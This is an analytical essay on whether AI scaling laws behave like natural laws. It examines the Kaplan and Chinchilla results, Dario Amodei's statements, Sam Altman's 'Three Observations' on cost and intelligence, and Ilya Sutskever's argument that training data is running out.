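# AI lab leaders' claims that scaling trends behave like natural laws

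## What is a scaling law, and does Dario Amodei think it is a law of nature?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates an AI model's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it learned from, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known set of these formulas in a January 2020 paper. People have since come to use the word "law" for AI progress in general, and three of the field's leaders have encouraged this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes a decade of smooth improvement that he expects to continue. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources behind it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that the current way of training models must end because the supply of text is finite. Amodei helped write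 the 2020 paper and has talked more than most about what kind of law it contains.

Language models are trained in stages. The longest has usually been pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The model's loss is its average prediction error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. A loss of 3, in natural-log units, corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

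### The 2020 result

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power of model size (with an exponent of about 0.076), data (about 0.095) and compute (about 0.050), provided in each case that the other two were not in short supply.

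For compute, the formula is L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A loss of 3, equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, becomes 2.67, equivalent to choosing among 14 or 15. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off the new figure. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that returns diminish with scale.

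People were impressed by how steady this slow fall was. The compute relation held across eight orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are like. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their own laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They also calculated that the formulas must fail at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, where the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows.

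Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 team had advised putting most new compute into size. Chinchilla, the 2022 team's 70-billion-parameter model, beat a model four times as large that had used the same compute. Part of the disagreement arose because the 2020 team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. The best recipe therefore depended partly on how people trained their models, and not only on anything fixed about language. The 2022 formula also includes a constant term, an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, below which loss cannot fall.

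### Laws, fitted lines and calendars

The applied mathematician Nathan Garland has compared AI's scaling laws to both wind-tunnel testing and Moore's law. The two comparisons have different implications, because only wind-tunnel scaling is backed by physical theory. Engineers can test a small model aircraft in a wind tunnel because the equations of fluid motion imply that air behaves the same way around a small wing and a large one when certain ratios match. They can also use those equations to work out where the method will stop working. Moore's law began when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling at regular intervals and projected that the trend would continue.

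AI's scaling laws, like Moore's law, are empirical regularities, meaning patterns that have held so far without a theory that requires them to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines them as local empirical models rather than universal theorems because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

Unlike Moore's law, which describes progress over time, Kaplan's formula relates loss to compute and has no time variable. If every company stopped buying compute tomorrow, the formula would still hold, but the yearly improvement that came from scale would stop.

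In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei distinguished scaling from other sources of AI progress. He gave a hypothetical example in which a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million 40%, and one costing $100 million 60%. New ideas and better chips then shift the whole curve, so that the same result costs less. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone shifted it by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and by 2025 he guessed that the shift was a factor of about 4 a year. Companies spend the savings on bigger training runs, limited only by their funds. A chart of AI progress by year therefore combines the fitted relation between training cost and performance with the effects of new inventions and repeated decisions to spend more.

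### What Amodei has said

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why adding compute to a wide enough range of data produces intelligence. Amodei replied that nobody knew and that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact". He said that a model's loss is predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but that the arrival of a particular skill, such as arithmetic or programming, is not. He compared the difference to that between average weather and the weather on one day. Kaplan and colleagues had left the same question open in 2020, when they wrote that someone still needed to check whether lower loss would translate into better performance on relevant tasks.

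Amodei's best-known disclaimer dates from November 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he calls "scaling laws" a misnomer, like "Moore's law", because they are empirical regularities and "not laws of the universe". He would bet on them continuing but is not certain they will. He says he has "nothing but inductive inference" to support the belief that the next two years will resemble the last ten. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a Bloomberg story in which Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, declined to comment and referred the reporters, who had also asked about a model whose release was in doubt, to the podcast.

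In the same conversation, Amodei likened scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients: bigger networks, longer training and more data. If only one is added, the reaction stops when the others run out. This fits the bottlenecks that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Chemists can work out their proportions from atomic theory, but AI researchers estimate theirs from fitted curves, and they revised those estimates considerably between 2020 and 2022.

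He also had a guess at why the curves are so smooth. Amodei trained as a physicist, and he started from 1/f noise, a kind of electrical noise whose strength declines steadily as frequency rises. Patterns in language may become rarer in a similar way. A few are extremely common, such as the word "the" or the pairing of nouns with verbs. Grammatical agreement, sentence structure and the themes of paragraphs come next, followed by a long tail of rarer patterns. A small network has room only for the common ones. Making it larger lets it learn some of the rarer ones, which lower the average loss by less because they come up less often. If the frequency of the patterns declines smoothly, the loss should also fall smoothly as the network grows.

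Amodei called this "pure speculation". The guess is attractive because it would explain both the smoothness and the diminishing returns. It would also mean that the exponent depends largely on the statistics of the training material. Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results depended on the structure of natural language. Amodei responds that later work in 2020 found the same pattern in images, video and mathematics. Those findings make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of language, but they don't provide a derivation of it.

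By January 2026, Amodei's tone had changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, he wrote that behind the swings of public opinion there had been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. He also restated the scaling laws, writing that as compute and training tasks are added, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill his company can measure. He wrote that if the exponential continues, which he said was "not certain", it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

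The following month he sat down again with Patel, for Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei means that the climb from the level of a school student to that of a top expert is almost over, though the title sounds like a forecast of a slowdown. Patel raised the main gap in the evidence, which was that no publicly known scaling law existed for reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks well. Pretraining, by contrast, had public trends across many orders of magnitude. Patel asked him what exactly the hypothesis now was.

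Amodei said it was the one he had held since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its claim is that clever new methods matter little and a short list of things matters a lot. He thought he had listed seven:

- raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal that earns a reward
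- two further items to do with normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei said reinforcement learning was showing the same scaling as pretraining. He said other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks.

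This is thinner evidence than the 2020 paper offered, because Amodei described some results in conversation that outsiders cannot inspect, while Kaplan and colleagues published their exponents, ranges and failures. Contest scores also behave differently from loss because they cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on a chart of scores has to bend. Amodei had made the same point to Fridman about a coding benchmark, where he expected an S-shaped curve. Similar-looking lines over a limited range are good reason to keep training, but they do not establish that RL follows the same law as pretraining.

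Amodei said he was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, by which he means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. In April, he told the Financial Times that he saw nothing slowing down, as quoted by The Decoder in *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"* (2026).

Amodei's strongest wording came in June 2026, in an essay urging governments to act faster. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. The 2020 formulas relate compute to loss, which falls more and more slowly, and they do not predict an exponential increase in capabilities. In his own 2025 coding illustration, each tenfold increase in cost adds the same 20 percentage points. This is logarithmic growth,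 the same general shape as Altman's formula, and on that curve exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability. Other measures can show exponential growth. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025, but that is a trend over time, and revenue depends on customers and prices as well as on models.

### Does the confidence outrun the disclaimers?

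A person can consistently call something an empirical regularity and bet heavily on it, as people did successfully for decades with Moore's law. Amodei told Patel that when he first saw scaling, in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance. Going from 50% to 90% raises the odds from even to nine to one, which is reasonable if the progress in between was nine times more likely under his hypothesis than under the alternatives. That ratio is open to dispute, but it is not absurd.

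Amodei divides the remaining 10% between two kinds of risk. About half is for outside shocks, such as turmoil at several companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The other half is for tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, which he called his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty". In 2024 he had named another uncertainty. He told Fridman that models had reliably improved with scale, but that this "could just stop at some point for a reason we don't understand". If induction is all that supports the forecast, this risk ought to worry him most, yet by 2026 he gives it no share of its own. Fifteen more months of progress would justify shrinking it but hardly dropping it, since he had found no theory to replace the induction.

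It would be unfair to put too much weight on percentages Amodei gave in an interview, but his essays show a similar pattern. "Cannot possibly" is logically safe because it is conditional on the exponential continuing. However, nearly the whole argument depends on that condition, and no published scaling law implies that better prediction of text will lead to superiority at "essentially everything". That step is a judgement about what lower loss and higher task scores will be worth. He may well be right, but this is the scaling hypothesis, the broader belief that enlarging models, data and compute together will keep producing more capable AI, and it should not be treated as if it were as precise as a formula for loss.

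### A law that survives by changing

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, made a related complaint in his reading notes on the January essay. Amodei describes progress as jagged up close and smooth from a distance. Lockwood sees this as reinterpreting the scaling laws, much as people repeatedly reinterpreted Moore's law to preserve it. The comparison is fair, because Moore's law began as a count of components on a chip, and people later extended it to processor speed and then to computing performance in general. It could therefore appear to hold even when the original quantity or the original rate was faltering.

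The wording of AI's scaling laws has changed. In 2020 they related compute, data and model size to loss. In Amodei's 2025 essay on DeepSeek, they related the scale of training to results on a range of cognitive tasks. A year later the inputs included "training tasks" as well as compute, which allows for reinforcement learning, and by June 2026 the output was general cognitive capability. A reader who knew only the latest version would not notice if the original relationship with loss weakened.

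Amodei defends the hypothesis by saying it was never only about pretraining. He says the 2017 document was not specifically about language models and drew on robotics and on game-playing systems that learned by RL. Patel's 2023 interview supports him and shows that he did not invent the broad version to cover a failure. The interview took place before the companies turned to RL for reasoning. Asked then what he would conclude if a much larger model turned out no better, whatever its architecture, Amodei said he would blame the objective of predicting the next word, which might let common trivia drown out rare but essential information. The remedy, he said, would be some form of RL. In the DeepSeek essay he also acknowledged that what is being scaled changes from time to time.

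The drawback of a broader hypothesis is that it rules out less. Amodei's list includes an objective that can keep scaling, so if returns dry up under one objective, a defender can say it was the wrong kind. Numerical stability allows a similar defense. Amodei recalled to Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to level off until researchers found the right "unblocker". That is useful engineering experience, but if defenders attribute every plateau to a blocker nobody has found yet, no plateau can count against the hypothesis.

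One disappointing model would not refute the broad version of Amodei's claim, since its makers might have used too little data or trained it badly. A serious test would set its conditions in advance. Suppose a company named its objective, increased compute, data and training time together a hundredfold, kept the training stable, and found that scores on tasks outside the training set had flattened far below their maximum. If other companies found the same with different objectives and architectures, that would be strong evidence against the broad version. So would RL gains limited to the tasks a model had practised, because Amodei expects broad RL training to generalize as broad pretraining did. His ten-year forecast is a poorer test because it could fail for reasons that have little to do with scaling, such as a war or a collapse in funding.

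The hypothesis could be wrong even if AI kept improving. According to the hypothesis, cleverness matters little, yet Amodei guesses that new ideas and hardware shift the curve by a factor of four a year, which compounds to a factor of 64 over three years. That is not far short of the growth in spending he expected between 2024 and 2027, from roughly $1 billion to $100 billion. He can reply that such advances move the curve without changing its shape, and that companies need many chips to develop them. But if new methods kept raising capabilities at the present pace while compute stood still, he would be wrong about the cause of progress, even though capabilities would have risen as fast as he predicted.

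## Do Sam Altman's three observations hold?

In February 2025, Sam Altman published *Three Observations*, a blog post about the economics of AI. He gave a logarithmic formula for intelligence, wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and argued that extra intelligence is so valuable that investment has no reason to stop growing. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Researchers have tracked prices closely, and they have measured loss and test scores, though not intelligence itself. Altman offered no measurements to support his claim about value.

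### Intelligence as a logarithm

According to Altman, an AI model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what its developers put into training and running it. By resources he mainly means data and two kinds of compute: the compute used for training, and inference compute, which a trained model uses to produce answers. The equation is I = a log₁₀(R) + b, where I is intelligence, R is resources, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in R adds the same amount, a, to I. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion therefore adds only as much intelligence as raising it from $10 million to $100 million, though it costs a hundred times as much.

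Altman wrote that the scaling laws behind his first observation are accurate over many orders of magnitude. However, the published laws predict loss rather than intelligence, and those of Kaplan and colleagues do not cover inference compute. A power law also has a different shape from the logarithm Altman describes. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 11%, while a logarithmic line with the same starting slope lowers it by 11.5%. After six tenfold increases, the power law has cut loss by 50% and the line by 69%. The line reaches zero loss, which would mean perfect prediction of text, before the ninth increase is complete. The two would be indistinguishable over a single tenfold increase, but the 2020 measurements covered eight.

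Altman could make his formula fit the power law by choosing a suitable unit of intelligence. If intelligence means the negative logarithm of loss, the power law becomes exactly his equation. If it means one divided by loss, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies intelligence by about 1.12, so the gains grow instead of staying equal. The loss data don't favor either unit.

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It argues that experiments could refute the claim that error falls as a power of compute. The claim that new cognitive abilities appear as error falls is harder to refute, because it doesn't predict exactly which abilities will appear or when, and because researchers lack good measures of them. Intelligence, the left-hand side of Altman's formula, presents the same problem. Still, lower loss has coincided with improvements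 that people could see for themselves. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives the example of GPT-3, whose writing was plainly better than that of the smaller GPT-2.

Test scores come closer to what Altman seems to mean. Amodei had described mathematics scores that rose with the logarithm of RL training time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier measurements in which scores rose with the logarithm of inference compute until models neared the maximum score, and followed an S-shaped curve as training compute grew. If each tenfold increase in compute doubled the odds of a right answer, a model that started at 50% would go to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. The early gains look fairly even, but the later ones shrink.

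Gundlach and colleagues' data also show how much of the recent progress came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores improved only about half as fast with the cost of running the test held constant. The effect was much smaller for competition mathematics and software engineering, where the best models progressed 14% and 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. The researchers suggest that RL may explain the difference, since it can raise scores without directly making answers more expensive. That explanation still fits Altman's formula, which counts training compute among the resources.

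If resources grow by a constant factor each year, a logarithmic formula predicts steady progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, tested several curves against four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so the data cannot separate their effects. Either resources began to grow faster or each tenfold increase began to produce a larger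 gain. In the second case, Altman's *a* is not a constant, and it appears to differ between kinds of task.

### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) disputes the idea that scale reliably improves performance. She criticizes legislation that treats a model as riskier once its training compute passes a fixed amount. She notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B, with 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B, also beats that model. She also plots two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models. Over that period, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

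Hooker's explanation is that methods determine how much a unit of compute improves a model. Removing duplicates from the training text, pruning poor material, and teaching a model to follow instructions after pretraining can all substitute for size. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker argued in a later essay that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that results on practical tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

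Part of the reply is that a model's parameter count doesn't measure the compute used to train it. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that companies now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B took more compute to train than Llama 2 70B, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Companies also use distillation, in which they train a small model to match a larger one, for example on text that the larger one generated. Some of the compute behind a good small model was therefore used to train the larger one.

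Hooker's pairs also come from different developers using different data and methods. Researchers have to hold those fixed to test whether compute helps. The 2020 and 2022 scaling studies largely did so and found steady gains. Beren (2026), who has trained models, thinks the subject is more complicated than people assume, but *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* still calls the benefit of more compute "obviously true at some level". Hooker does not deny it either, and describes size as "the most de-risked tool we have to unlock new gains".

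Her objection does show that Altman's formula lacks a variable. A better version would be I = a log₁₀(E × R) + b, where E is efficiency, or how much developers get out of each unit of resources. If E grows fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a company gains a full step about every 20 months without spending more. Compute still matters in this version, but a company with better methods can beat one with more chips.

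### A tenfold fall in price every year

Altman's second observation is easier to check. The list prices do not support his example, a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI gave GPT-4's price in a November 2023 announcement, and Willison (2024) recorded GPT-4o's in July 2024, when OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced a smaller model. The last two rows of the table come from OpenAI's September 2026 price list.

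| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Times cheaper than GPT-4 (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o (July 2024) | $5 | $15 | 6, 4 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200, 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | $10 | $50 | 3, 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 300, 120 |

The average of 200 and 100 is 150, so Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind. Whether it offers the same "given level of AI" as GPT-4 depends on the test. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 86% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and OpenAI reported 82% for the mini model. In a public ranking based on which answers people preferred, the mini model placed well above GPT-4.

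The example also fits poorly with the rule it is meant to illustrate. A 150-fold fall in 16 months is about 43-fold a year. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, it cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 on Epoch AI's blended price, which works out to three input tokens for every output token. That price drop is roughly fourfold a year. Moore's law, which Altman gave as a doubling every 18 months, comes to about 1.6-fold a year.

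The prices of other models support Altman's claim better. In the month he published the post, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% on MMLU at a blended price of $0.18 per million tokens, against $37.50 for GPT-4 less than two years earlier. By that measure, the price of GPT-4's performance had fallen about 200-fold, or roughly 16-fold a year. Epoch AI compared models on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Most of these rates are well above Altman's tenfold, but Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines had come in the latest year and might not last.

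Later work gives lower figures. Gundlach and colleagues covered April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of comparing prices per token, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token but use many more tokens. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it rested on so few models that the data were also consistent with no decline. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year within the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold within the lowest.

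*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. The price halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years in the middle class, the latter close to Moore's law as Altman stated it. These figures miss some of the buyer's gain because models within a class also improve. The cheap rows in the table show the same thing, with Luna in 2026 costing only a little less than GPT-4o mini did in 2024. Altman's tenfold annual fall is a fair rule of thumb for the price of a fixed test score from 2023 to 2025, but the rates vary too widely to treat it as a constant.

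Altman supported his claim about cost with evidence about prices. A price includes the seller's profit, so competition can lower it even if running the model costs as much as before. The investment firm a16z wrote in November 2024 that open models, which anyone can host, had lowered prices by cutting profit margins, and it thought the decline might slow. To estimate how much of the decline was technical, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, whose sellers have little room for a markup. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found a decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

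A threefold gain is still remarkable, but the difference between threefold and tenfold matters a great deal in forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or more people. It finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the simulations that used the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, and in 85% of those that used the fastest fifth.

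Cheaper tokens have not made the best AI cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best available result costs ten times as much. They cite OpenAI spending about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a reasoning test. Per token, GPT-6 Astra costs more than GPT-4o did two years earlier. Altman's first two observations affect the cost of using AI in opposite ways, since a given level of performance gets cheaper while each further improvement requires more resources.

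### From value to investment

Altman's third observation is an argument about money:

- Each equal step in intelligence requires about ten times the resources of the one before.
- The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".
- Therefore there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

Each step on an exponential curve multiplies value by the same number, while on a super-exponential curve the multiplier grows. Suppose the first model costs 1 and is worth 1, and each later model costs ten times as much as the last. If every step multiplies value by 12, the first three models are worth 1, 12 and 144 against costs of 1, 10 and 100, and investors get a better return each time. If every step multiplies value by 5, the models are worth 1, 5 and 25, and the third costs four times what it is worth. Both curves are exponential,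 but the investment pays in the long run only if the multiplier exceeds ten.

Altman's conclusion can hold without super-exponential growth in value, and over a short period such growth may not be enough. If value is multiplied by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in successive steps, investors lose money on five models before the sixth is profitable. But if the first model costs 1 and is worth 100, a constant multiplier of 5 keeps the spending profitable for six more steps. Altman limited his claim to "the near future", where the initial ratio of value to cost matters as much as how value grows.

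Altman gave no figures for either intelligence or its socioeconomic value. He asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do tasks lasting up to a couple of days, then a million such agents, then the same in every field of knowledge work. This example describes abundant intelligence but doesn't show how much more a smarter agent would be worth.

Tadepalli's model offers some support for the idea that a more capable AI model would be worth a lot more. He considers it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If numbers cannot make up for a lack of ability, a more capable model can do work that cheap copies of a weaker one cannot.

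In the same model, the tasks that AI cannot do also limit total research output. With unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, output is proportional to h^(−1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, so each halving of h raises the maximum output about 5.9-fold. If each step of intelligence halved the remaining human tasks, the maximum would grow exponentially, but by less than the tenfold rise in cost. If each step removed about 60% of those tasks instead, output would keep up with cost, so the conclusion depends on a modest difference in how much each step automates. Research output is not the same as economic value, however, and Tadepalli did not design the model to test Altman's claim.

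Even if AI is very valuable to society, the companies that invest in it could still lose money. Altman compared AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, a company has to sell ten times as much of it each year just to keep its revenue steady. Altman expects lower prices to bring much more use, and they may, but much of the value would then go to customers.

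Falling costs also help his case. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a step that needs ten times today's spending would need only 2.5 times today's spending a year from now. A multiplier of 5 would then be enough. But a company would have to wait a year to benefit, while its competitors went ahead.

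## Did pretraining end, as Ilya Sutskever said it would?

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, Ilya Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He had left OpenAI earlier that year to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He argued that better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters of computers keep adding compute, but that data isn't growing because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached peak data.

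Amodei and Altman extend a trend into the future, while Sutskever argued that pretraining would end because the supply of data is finite. His argument is also lawlike, and in one respect it is sturdier, since it takes no theory of deep learning to know that a fixed supply cannot meet growing demand forever. Under the Chinchilla recipe, model size and training data grow in equal proportion. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so quadrupling compute calls for twice the data. A company that quadrupled its compute every year would use up a stock ten times the size of its present training set in little more than three years.

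However, the argument does not give a date or a level of loss at which progress must stop. It also assumes that models learn from text people have written and get a fixed amount out of each page. The fossil-fuel comparison shows how such assumptions can fail. American oil output peaked in 1970, about when the geologist M. King Hubbert had forecast, but passed that peak in 2018 because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale. Text can also be reused, unlike oil, though a model gains less from training on the same page a second time. According to a news report of the talk, *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, Sutskever himself believed existing data could still take AI further.

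### What he expected instead

Sutskever speculated about three things that could follow pretraining: agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), synthetic data (training material that models generate), and more inference compute, as in OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. He admitted that even working out what synthetic data should mean was a challenge.

Sutskever then showed a graph from evolutionary biology that plots the brain mass of mammals against their body mass on logarithmic axes. Most species fall along one straight line, but hominids, humans and their extinct relatives, fall along a steeper one. He took this as a precedent for finding a different kind of scaling. The graph does show that a regular relation can change for one branch of a family, but it gives no reason to think that researchers will find a steeper scaling relation for AI.

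The talk was less surprising because Sutskever had told Reuters a month earlier that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and researchers were now back in an age of discovery. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a commentary written the day after the Reuters report, treated this as a major concession because Sutskever was perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis.

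Amodei answered the data argument that same month, in his conversation with Lex Fridman. He agreed that the internet has a limited amount of good text, but expected companies to get around the limit. One way was synthetic data, and his example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go from scratch and surpassed human players entirely by playing against itself. The other was reasoning models, whose written-out thinking he described as another kind of synthetic data, combined with reinforcement learning. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example applies better to mathematics and programming than to subjects where answers are hard to check.

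Amodei and Sutskever therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Both expected synthetic data and reasoning to provide some of the gains that had come from pretraining. Sutskever saw this as the end of an era, while Amodei saw it as a continuation of the scaling hypothesis, which he had never confined to pretraining.

Sutskever explained the idea at more length in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He now dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, "plus or minus". He still called data "very clearly finite", but said pretraining would run out of it "at some point", and he had heard that Google might have found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models. He said scaling had appealed to companies as a low-risk way to invest, because they knew they would get something from more data and compute, while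 research offers no such assurance.

Sutskever had read on Twitter that companies were already using more compute for RL than for pretraining. RL needs a lot of compute because a model has to produce a long attempt at a task and then learns relatively little from the result. Sutskever was reluctant to call this scaling and asked whether it was the most productive use of compute. He suggested a value function as one improvement, which would estimate partway through a task how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows it was a mistake before the game ends.

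Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student does nearly as well after 100 hours and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever said that making everything a hundred times larger would make a difference, but he did not think it would transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that current methods would keep improving without a stall but that "something important" would still be missing, a position compatible with years of falling loss.

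### The reports of a slowdown

In late 2024, there was other evidence for Sutskever's claim. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* describes press leaks about disappointing results from larger models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but advises against reading too much into them because pretraining is only one part of building a model.

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It cost $75 per million input tokens, two and a half times GPT-4's original price. Altman warned users that it was not a reasoning model and would not top the benchmarks, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months. Many people saw this as confirmation that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

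Nobody outside OpenAI could check at the time, because the company did not publish its models' loss. When it later did, the data showed that GPT-4.5 predicted text distinctly better than other models released around the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the data as putting GPT-4.5 level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. More pretraining had lowered the loss, much as the scaling laws predict. Customers were disappointed because the lower loss was worth so little to them at GPT-4.5's price, when smaller models with reasoning training did better on hard problems.

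### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what people see in modern AI comes from training a very good predictor of data, and that people should therefore track progress on the predictor. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

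According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the post, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on code and GPT-4 about 0.91. These correspond to choosing among 2.7 and 2.5 equally likely tokens, far fewer than for ordinary prose, because code is repetitive. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss then improved very little for almost three years, and Mowshowitz finds hardly any difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, and the loss has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

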